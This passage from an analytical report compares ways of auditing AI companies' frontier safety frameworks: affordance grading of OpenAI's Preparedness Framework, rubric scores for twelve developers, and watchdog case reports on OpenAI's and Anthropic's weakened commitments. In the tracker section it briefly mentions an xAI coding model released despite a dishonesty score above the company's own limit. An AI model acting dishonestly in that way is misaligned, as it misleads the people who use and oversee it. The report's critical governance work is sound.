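Other parts of version 2 are more exact. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. The security appendix requires employees to use multi-factor authentication, which an inspector could easily check. OpenAI is therefore more precise about when a model becomes dangerous than about when its safeguards are good enough.

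The advisers' use of baseline risk also creates a possible loophole. Under section 4.3, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes because of a competitor's release, and meet other conditions. But under section 4.2, the advisers are already supposed to consider other developers' releases when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to acknowledge this. OpenAI may intend the conditions in section 4.3 to apply in both cases, but it has not written that down.

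### Affordance analysis of the Preparedness Framework

Coggins and Saeri examine the framework's affordances, the actions it makes possible for each person who applies it. The psychologist James Gibson developed the idea to explain perception, and designers later adopted it. The study uses the version developed by the sociologist Jenny Davis, one of its co-authors.

Davis's scheme has six grades. A car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt "demands" that the driver wear it, while a car that only beeps "requests" it. Demands and requests are pressures the object initiates. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the object responds to what the user is already trying to do, and "allow" is neutral. Demands and refusals are the strongest grades because the user cannot work around them.

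| Grade | Example that the study finds in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Demand | None |
| Request | Evaluating models for their ability to assist cyberattacks |
| Encourage | Deploying models with "Medium" capabilities |
| Discourage | Recommending extra safeguards for "Medium" capabilities |
| Refuse | Safety advisers blocking a decision by the company's leadership |
| Allow | The leadership rejecting the advisers' recommendations |

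The grade can depend on the person as well as the object, so Davis also considers whether people know about a possible action and have the skill and standing to take it.

Coggins and Saeri found that, of the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, OpenAI requests some systematic evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, and merely allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They therefore conclude that OpenAI does not prioritise the last two groups, 21 categories in total, for evaluation.

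That number is less informative than it sounds because the repository includes environmental harm, worse jobs and the welfare of AI systems, whereas OpenAI limits this framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The gaps within the three prioritised categories are more informative. For example, OpenAI requests evaluations for biological and chemical weapons but only research on nuclear and radiological ones, and it requests neither for lethal autonomous weapons.

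### Who makes the decision

The study then graded what version 2 lets three actors do: OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee; the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company; and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

According to OpenAI's appendix on decision-making, the leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair and is responsible for resourcing the work. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its recommendations or decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership also makes every final decision, "including accepting any residual risks".

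The board is the only check above the leadership. Its committee can review decisions and require information, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. Coggins and Saeri grade this oversight as a request, which is fair because the text does not oblige the committee to review any particular decision. They also argue that the committee lacks independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads it, but they cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of its original members. That September, OpenAI reconstituted the committee without Altman and made Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, its chair. The criticism was therefore a year out of date when the study appeared, though this doesn't affect the finding that the chief executive can overrule the advisers.

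These powers also affect what "sufficiently minimized" means. Suppose the advisers find that a model's safeguards are inadequate, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and releases the model anyway. OpenAI would arguably have broken its promise, because the framework makes the advisers responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. But the wording also supports the reply that accepting the risk was the leadership's decision, and that the leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient.

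### Five sentences graded both ways

The table below shows grades for five passages from version 2 under both schemes. Coggins and Saeri graded only the passage about adjusting safeguards, so the other affordance grades are extrapolated from their reasoning.

| Wording | Obligation ladder | Affordance grade | OpenAI's room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Top (present tense) | Request | OpenAI decides what is sufficient |
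| Systems at High "must have safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Top ("must") | Request | The same undefined standard |
| At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Top, if read as "we will halt" | Request | OpenAI specifies the safeguards |
| OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones | Third ("could") | Allow or encourage | OpenAI assesses whether the conditions hold |
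| "If we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, OpenAI "will work with third-parties" | Top ("will") | Request at most | OpenAI decides whether testing is warranted and feasible |

Four of the five are on the top rung of the ladder, yet none is graded as a demand. The two schemes can both be right because the ladder measures the force of the wording, while the affordance grade depends on whether the person making the decision can get around it.

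The sentence about third parties shows the weakness of grading verbs alone. OpenAI "will" arrange outside testing, but only if it considers it warranted and only "when available and feasible". A promise that "we aim to have outsiders test every model at High" would be one rung lower on the ladder but might commit the company to more. Zhu rejected using the ladder alone because it would miss changes in scope, actor and consequence. Zhu's rule that the developer must be the grammatical subject, if read literally, also excludes the "must" sentence, whose subject is "covered systems".

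A weak verb such as "could" usually indicates a weak promise, but with "could adjust" OpenAI is giving itself permission to depart from a stronger one. The conditions on that permission are its binding part, so an auditor should grade them separately.

The instruction to halt development, which seems the strictest of the five, appears in a column of "safeguard guidelines" and applies only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, it would let OpenAI resume work once it had written those measures down, but section 4.2 separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

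The distinction became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company listed stricter security controls and paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet them. Later that month, a significant share of its Astra work was still on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Readers who remembered only "halt further development" would have expected all development of Astra to stop.

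OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary controls by listing them, or that being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold is different from the model reaching it. The second argument is harder to make because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework cites cases where the company treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. But citing past decisions does not commit OpenAI to doing the same every time.

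### Whether the scale determines the result

Coggins and Saeri's main finding is that version 2 of OpenAI's framework does not demand any evaluation. They argue this partly on the grounds that the framework "is materially nothing more than a PDF file". If that were enough, no voluntary policy could contain a demand, however strict its wording. Meta's 2025 promise not to release high-risk models would be graded the same as a vague statement of good intentions, and the finding would reveal little about OpenAI in particular.

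The study also applies this reasoning unevenly. Coggins and Saeri conclude that the framework "refuses" to let the advisers block the leadership, and "refuse" is as strong a grade as "demand". If a PDF can receive the first grade, it should be able to receive the second. They could reply that the chief executive has authority over the advisers with or without the PDF, while a demand on the chief executive would need someone else to enforce it. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns institutional power, not the file format. They also suggest applying their method to the EU AI Act, a document that gets its force from regulators and courts.

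Their better argument is about who has the power to decide. A chief executive who can appoint the advisers, overrule them and decide without them doesn't need their consent to skip an evaluation. Only the board could intervene, and the framework doesn't require it to. A different framework could earn a better grade under this argument, for example by making release conditional on an independent body's approval.

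The claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is weaker. The main evidence is that version 2 drops the terms "low" and "medium", which OpenAI says "were not operationally involved" in its work. Removing a label doesn't encourage anyone to release a model. The study also cites a passage stating that the advisers "may" recommend no further action if a model does not reach High. "May" gives permission, so "allow" would be a better grade. The study's example is o1, a model with two Medium ratings, but OpenAI released o1 in 2024, before version 2.

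The phrase "'Medium' capabilities for 'severe harm'" also makes the finding sound more alarming than the evidence warrants. Readers might take it to mean that OpenAI knowingly releases models that could readily help kill thousands of people. In version 2, OpenAI claims that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Critics who doubt this need evidence about the models, which the missing label does not provide.

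The choice of passages is another problem. Coggins and Saeri list ten passages in their tables of what the three actors can do, but omit the promise not to deploy, the statement that systems at High "must" have safeguards and the instruction to halt development. The grades might have stayed the same, since the leadership's powers apply to all three, but because Coggins and Saeri find no demands, they should show how they graded the passages most likely to count as demands.

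Coggins and Saeri do not report coder agreement or describe two people grading the same passage independently. Some of their grades suggest that independent double grading would have been useful. In one place they write that the clause on competitors "encourages" more tolerance of dangerous deployments, and in another that it "allows" such deployments. They also use "requests" for both the leadership's duty to fund evaluations and its power to appoint the advisers. Zhu reports agreement on whether a change was material, what happened to the commitment and whether the developer announced the change. Neither study measures how often two readers would give the same sentence the same grade for strength.

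### Whether SB 53 changes the grades

The study appeared in September 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This weakens the argument that a framework has no legal force.

However, OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the Act. When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond legal requirements, so the Act may not cover those practices. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making for more detail, but it is unclear whether this makes the appendix legally binding. If it does, OpenAI would have to follow a procedure that gives the chief executive the final decision.

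Even a legal duty might not count as a "demand" under a strict definition, because a company could break it and pay the penalty. It would be more practical to treat the law as part of the institutional conditions in Davis's scheme and grade a legally enforceable promise higher than a voluntary one.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". To prove that OpenAI had broken this hedged promise, California's attorney general would first have to establish what those phrases require. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months, which a court could verify much more easily, from the dates alone.

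## Scoring frameworks against a checklist

Close reading is slow, and studying five sentences of OpenAI's framework doesn't tell an analyst whether another developer's framework is better. A checklist, or rubric, makes that comparison possible. The analyst lists what a good framework should contain, finds the passages relevant to each item, and grades how well they meet it. The analyst then weights the grades and combines them into a total.

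*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) introduced this approach. Others had already compared a few company policies with British government guidance, but the rubric offered general criteria and a grading scale. Its seven criteria concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more specific, and each criterion receives a grade from A to F.

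Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks with their rubric. They acknowledged that many of its seven criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that all seven count equally although they probably don't matter equally. They suggested three ways to apply the rubric: surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies (in which participants grade, discuss and then revise their grades), and audits. Only an auditor would see confidential information, which would help in judging one of the criteria, how likely the company is to keep its promises.

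Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied a much finer rubric to all twelve developers. They published their scores in December 2025 and revised them in March 2026. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, treating risks with safeguards, and governance. They score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%.

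They scored only the frameworks. An earlier edition had also counted system cards and research papers, which favoured large companies because they publish more.

### From quotation to score

One criterion is whether a developer would notice if its safeguards stopped being good enough. For a high grade, a framework should describe continuous monitoring, justify confidence that the monitoring would detect a problem, and analyse how the monitoring might fail.

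The main relevant provision in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Stelling and colleagues commended the company for having a post-deployment process, but wanted to know how often it checks and what would require an update. They gave it 50%, which on their scale means partial implementation with important gaps.

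This criterion makes up 40% of the group on monitoring safeguards. That group is 40% of the part on monitoring, which is half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total:

$$0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.25 = 0.02$$

The criterion is therefore worth two points out of 100, and Google DeepMind earned one of them.

Half marks seem generous for this wording, because "may" is on the third rung of Zhu's obligation ladder and "if deemed necessary" lets the company set the standard. Yet no developer scored higher on this criterion. The scale grades frameworks mainly on how much detail they give, from "not mentioned at all" to "exceptional depth", so a heavily hedged passage on the right topic can still earn marks.

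### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Developer | Version scored | Score | Newer version by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 (Apr 2025) | 33% | No |
| G42 | Feb 2025 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 1.1 (Feb 2025) | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1 (Feb 2025) | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | Feb 2025 | 18% | No |
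| xAI | Aug 2025 | 16% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Feb 2025 | 16% | No |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | No |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | Yes |
| Cohere | Feb 2025 | 8% | No |

The median is 18%. Six of the twelve scores, including the highest, now describe texts that the developer has replaced.

The rubric is useful for finding what all the frameworks lack, which is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. No developer scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk it doesn't already know about. OpenAI promised a process for this in its 2023 framework, but dropped it in version 2 and scored zero. All twelve developers scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

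Stelling and colleagues also took the highest score any developer earned on each criterion and combined these using the same weights. The result was 54%, three times the median, which suggests that developers could improve a lot by copying each other. On 16 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a company with weaker models faces less pressure to act on its promises, and so can promise more.

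### Wording lost between versions

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the wording before and after. These are some of the changes they list:

| Framework and topic | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing by external red teams (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) | "may also provide" such teams with unredacted publications |
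| xAI, law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, updates to safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
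| Google DeepMind, internal review | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's changes run from February to August 2025, and Google DeepMind's from version 2.0 to 3.0. Throughout the August text, xAI used "may" where it had written "would" in February. The February text was a draft, so "would" may only have described how a future policy was going to work. That makes the change weaker evidence of a broken promise, but the commitment to outside testing still disappeared.

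In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the "2x" in the research threshold was an example rather than a fixed threshold, but it gave outsiders a number and a period to compare with their own estimates. Version 3.0 gives them neither. The "appropriate governance function" may be the same three councils, but readers can no longer tell who is responsible for the decision.

The study lists the criteria on which each company lost marks, but not how many marks it lost. xAI's grades fell for outside verification, audits, incident procedures and information sharing. Google DeepMind's fell for risk thresholds, risk tolerance, monitoring of safeguards and internal advice. Those four Google DeepMind criteria carry about 7.4 of the 100 points. Even if version 2.0 had earned full marks on all of them, the revision would have lowered the company's total by at most 5.5 points, a drop that anyone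 following only the totals could easily overlook.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a developer may have made these changes because it learned that an old commitment was badly designed, or because it simplified its public text while improving its internal process. They argue that without a changelog or a published rationale, outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects learning or weakening. (Zhu's silent revision rate measures how much of a revision the developer leaves unannounced.) Their comparison lists only losses, so it doesn't establish that either framework became weaker overall.

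They contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. That was a bigger retreat than any in the table, but Anthropic explained it at length. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Critics can at least dispute these reasons, though the promise is still gone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains a dated changelog going back to version 1.0.

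### How much depends on the scorer

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until disagreement was minimal, according to Stelling and colleagues' December edition. That edition gives no figure for coder agreement, and the reviewers weren't independent coders because they had seen the first scores.

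Neither Meta nor OpenAI changed its framework between the previous edition and the March revision, so any change in their scores came from the scorers. On the promise to halt development if safeguards fall short, Meta went from 75% to 50% and OpenAI from 25% to 50%. The revision still praises Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt and a clear process for deciding, yet gives it the same score as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

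No developer's total moved by more than about one point between the editions, because the changes in grades on individual criteria were small and partly cancelled out. The totals are therefore more stable than the grades, but an auditor checking a particular promise would want to use the grades.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scored 49% on governance and OpenAI scored 35%. OpenAI has the higher average across the other three dimensions, and it would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three shared the rest equally. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, because SaferAI, the group behind the ratings, helped write the framework of third-placed G42.

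*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a rubric for countries' AI rules. It accepts that detailed criteria reduce unstructured judgement but still require interpretation. It recommends having several independent evaluators score the rules, and keeping each version of the rubric with the reasons for any change.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which applies the same kind of scoring to how much developers disclose about their models, shows why rubric versions matter. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which the index presents as a deterioration. But the 2025 edition also introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

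Agreement between rubrics can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The SaferAI study ranks the three in the same order. However, the institute's July 2025 index used SaferAI's ratings as an input when assessing frameworks, so the two rankings may not be fully independent.

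### Contradictions that score well

None of the 65 criteria concerns whether one part of a framework agrees with another. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether to proceed. In Naver's framework, the board or its risk committee makes "the final decisions". Anthropic scored 75% for its decision procedure and Naver 90% for board oversight. A developer that copied both rules would give two bodies final authority and could still receive both scores. A careful scorer might notice the conflict, but the rubric doesn't require scorers to look for it. The 54% composite has the same problem, since nobody has checked that the best clauses from twelve documents would work together.

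Exceptions cause a similar difficulty. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down for its clause on adjusting safeguards to match competitors, under a 3.25-point criterion on whether each risk threshold has safeguards that keep risk tolerable. But the clause also qualifies safeguards that earn marks under other criteria, and the deduction does not reduce those marks.

The scorers recorded a similar allowance for Google DeepMind under a different criterion, the definition of risk tolerance. Google DeepMind has the highest score of all, 50%, on the criterion where OpenAI lost marks, even though, according to the scoring notes, safeguards should not be judged relative to other companies' risk tolerance.

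Splitting a decision procedure into separate criteria can also hide who has power. OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group and 50% for having people who can challenge management. Coggins and Saeri considered the group's role and its lack of a veto together, but the rubric just averages the two grades. An auditor could correct for this by checking the rest of the framework for exceptions and overrides before giving a high grade.

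Even a perfectly consistent framework could score highly without changing what its developer does. A numerical threshold, such as the one xAI set for honesty, can earn marks before anyone checks whether a model meets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

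## Case reports by watchdogs and commentators

Watchdogs and independent analysts start from a single promise that a developer has dropped, a change that barely affects a checklist total. They quote the old and new wording and check whether the developer told anyone about the change.

### From an archived copy to a finding

This kind of comparison needs no codebook. The analyst finds the earlier version, reads it beside the new one and notes which promises have changed or disappeared. The analyst then checks the developer's changelog and announcement, and reports any changes that neither document mentions.

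It helps to start with the old text and look for each promise in the new one, because a reader who starts with the new text can easily miss a promise that was deleted. Software that highlights differences works well for light edits, but when a developer reorganises the whole document, as OpenAI did in April 2025, nearly everything shows up as new. Keyword searches can also fail. OpenAI's 2023 framework has a promise about "fine-tuned" models, but the passage that replaced it in 2025 has "finetuning", without the hyphen. A search of the new version for "fine-tun" finds a footnote and a table entry, but not that passage.

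The analyst also needs a reliable copy of the old text. METR hopes that its archive of past versions will enable "comparison, and critique". The archive contains no verdicts, and METR also advises companies that are writing frameworks. Unofficial copies need more care. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, has a plain-text copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework. The copy comes with a warning that it may lack footnotes and tables, and OpenAI put all its risk thresholds in tables.

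Automatic archiving would help detect unexpected changes. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has tracked 56 documents from 12 AI services since November 2025, checking them twice a day. It mainly covers the rules for using AI products, but checking safety frameworks equally often would detect when a developer replaces a file without changing the version number, as Meta did in March 2025.

### Watchtower and other trackers

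The best-known tracker of this kind is probably Watchtower, a dashboard run by the nonprofit watchdog The Midas Project. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it covers changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sorts recent entries by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. The entries about changed rules come from comparing versions of a policy, while the others compare a policy with a particular release, such as a coding model that xAI launched despite a dishonesty score above the company's own limit.

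The Midas Project sometimes asks a company about a discrepancy before drawing a conclusion. When it asked Google whether an updated model had received new risk evaluations, it published both the spokesperson's first answer and a later, fuller one, which lets readers judge the explanation as well as the accusation.

Besides collecting incidents in Watchtower, The Midas Project has assessed how well all sixteen companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit followed through, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Because the assessment covers every company that made commitments there, a reader can work out what share fell short, which isn't possible with a collection of incidents.

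### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. By the next day, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler had accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

Adler's complaint was about fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected material. For example, a tester might fine-tune a model on virology to learn how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to find out the worst that each model could do by running tests for dangerous abilities on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector".

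In version 2, OpenAI wrote that testers should match their methods to the access they expect attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models private, and the new wording no longer clearly requires testers to fine-tune those models.

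None of the twelve items in version 2's changelog discloses this change. The closest is the sixth, which reads "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" (elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability). A reader would expect that to mean more thorough testing. OpenAI didn't mention fine-tuned models in its announcement either, so Adler was right that the company had not been open about the change.

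It is harder to say how much protection was lost. The "e.g." makes the release of weights only an example, so OpenAI could still fine-tune in other cases. Section 3.2 also lists customer fine-tuning among the changes that can bring a model back under the framework. Version 2 requires tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. These tests serve part of the old promise's purpose, but they don't replace training a model for a specific misuse.

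AI Lab Watch adds that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning promise while it was in force. If so, the revision brought the text closer to the company's practice, and the changelog mentioned neither the retreat nor the earlier lapse. Adler seems to have allowed for this in a fuller statement quoted by Euronews Next in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025). He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he still wanted OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off".

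Zvi Mowshowitz went through the new version section by section in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and warned more bluntly: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." OpenAI could reply that it introduced the list with "Key changes include" and so never claimed it was exhaustive. That is a fair defence for leaving out small edits, but a promise about worst-case testing is important enough to list.

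Comparing the two texts supports the warning, though Mowshowitz did not itemise what was missing. In 2023, OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties, new tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled, and a monthly risk report to its safety advisers, leadership and board. Version 2 has a weaker provision for outside testing and omits the other two promises, and none of these changes appears in the changelog.

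The table shows how differently OpenAI handled five of the changes.

| Topic | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Tests "also on fine-tuned versions" | Fine-tuning "if the weights will be released", as an example | No | No |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risk categories | Outside the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals' releases | No clause | OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards | "Clarify our focus on marginal risk" | "we may adjust our requirements" |
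| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit test results | Outside testing if OpenAI considers it warranted | No | No |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | None | "Deprioritize safety drills" | No |

OpenAI openly explained how it treated persuasion, including in the framework itself, where it argued that these risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In 2023, it had set the High threshold for persuasion at a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", one that could dramatically affect elections.

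Commentators who knew about the removal disagreed about whether it was wise. Mowshowitz objected that persuasion may be impossible to reverse, since people who have been persuaded may not want to undo it. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought OpenAI could reasonably use its terms of service instead, partly because persuasion is difficult to measure before release. AI Lab Watch also thought the removal was right.

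The clause on rivals' releases is a less clear case of disclosure. OpenAI's changelog lists it as a clarification, although the 2023 framework had no such clause. The entry mentions "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system, but not that OpenAI might lower its own safeguards. That possibility and its conditions appear in the announcement. An auditor therefore has to check everything the developer published about a revision before calling a change unannounced.

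Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling with the clause that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". AI Lab Watch welcomed the clause because OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, but doubted that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

News coverage introduced some errors that were not in the analysts' reports. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and OpenAI gave an example in which a model rated high for persuasion is released after safeguards lower its rating to medium. Mowshowitz, who had compared the texts, concluded that this was "not a functional change". The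 Euronews Next story listed "low" and "medium" among OpenAI's current risk levels, although version 2 had just removed them.

### Anthropic's RSP 3.0

Anthropic was far more open about its biggest retreat. In earlier versions of its policy, it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic confirmed this publicly and blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation.

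The new approach shows even in the policy's table of contents, which begins with recommendations for the whole industry and puts Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in an appendix. According to GovAI, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do, but now only recommends stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could go lower if competitors did, whereas it now starts lower and goes higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

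Anthropic also added a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it decided to proceed. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes these as "no hard commitments". If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable. GovAI stresses that the company did not weaken any existing safeguard.

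The old pause commitment was also less firm than many people thought, because a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, from 2024, it could consider loosening them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who compared only version 2.2 with version 3.0 would miss this earlier weakening and date all of it to 2026.

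GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Pausing would mean falling behind, and relying on the escape clause would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly rather than make a promise it would not keep.

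They still worried that a report admitting that a model is dangerous would probably cause less alarm than a broken promise to pause. They were also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might copy the looser commitments without the new reporting. Meta loosened its promise about high-risk models two months later, although the timing alone is not evidence that it was following Anthropic.

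Anthropic explained its most controversial change at length, but it also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, and GovAI found no explanation for this in the new text. GovAI speculates that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

Critics focused on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Gallagher cited a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

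Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked about an alleged earlier promise not to push forward the state of the art, they directed him to the RSP as the commitment he should hold Anthropic to. The written policy contained the escape clause throughout. If Habryka's account is right, what employees said about the policy was inconsistent with its text, and comparing versions would not have revealed this.

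### Karnofsky's objection

Habryka was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he objected to critics who treat any loosening as dishonourable. He thinks this makes people afraid to make mistakes, admit them and change things that don't work. He would have argued for a much less ambitious first RSP if he had expected it to be so hard to revise. He wants people to examine whether each change is good, without presuming that change is bad.

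Karnofsky's main example is the security that the old policy seemed to require for the next level of capability. He saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Admitting that a model had reached that level could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of it. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, the best argument for dropping the security promise is that it gave evaluators a reason to understate danger.

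Karnofsky also disputes that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year. That is some evidence that revising the policy isn't easy, but a slow internal process gives outsiders no say. Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old one had no advance notice.

This reply is mostly about whether the revision was a good idea, and it leaves open whether the developer told readers what had changed, which an auditor of texts can check. It does not answer Adler's criticism of OpenAI, because Adler accepted that dropping the fine-tuning promise might be right and asked only that OpenAI be candid about it. Karnofsky's position depends on disclosure, since nobody can judge a change on its merits without knowing about it.

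His worry about incentives does apply to case reports, though. Critics can easily find and criticise a loosened promise if the developer announces it, but they may miss it otherwise. If they treat announced and unannounced changes as equally dishonourable, developers have a reason to keep quiet. Auditors can reduce that incentive by recording separately whether a change loosened a promise and whether the developer disclosed it, and by giving credit for disclosure.

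### How much the cases prove

The clearest advantage of case reports is speed. Adler's criticism appeared in the press a day after OpenAI revised its framework, whereas Coggins and Saeri's study of the same document appeared five months later. Case reports are also easy to verify when they quote both versions of a framework. Mowshowitz and AI Lab Watch disagreed about whether OpenAI should have dropped persuasion and its category for unknown risks, but agreed that it had dropped both.

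A single reader can still miss things. Mowshowitz liked OpenAI's intention to tailor its tests to expected conditions, but did not mention that the same passage narrowed the promise about fine-tuned models.

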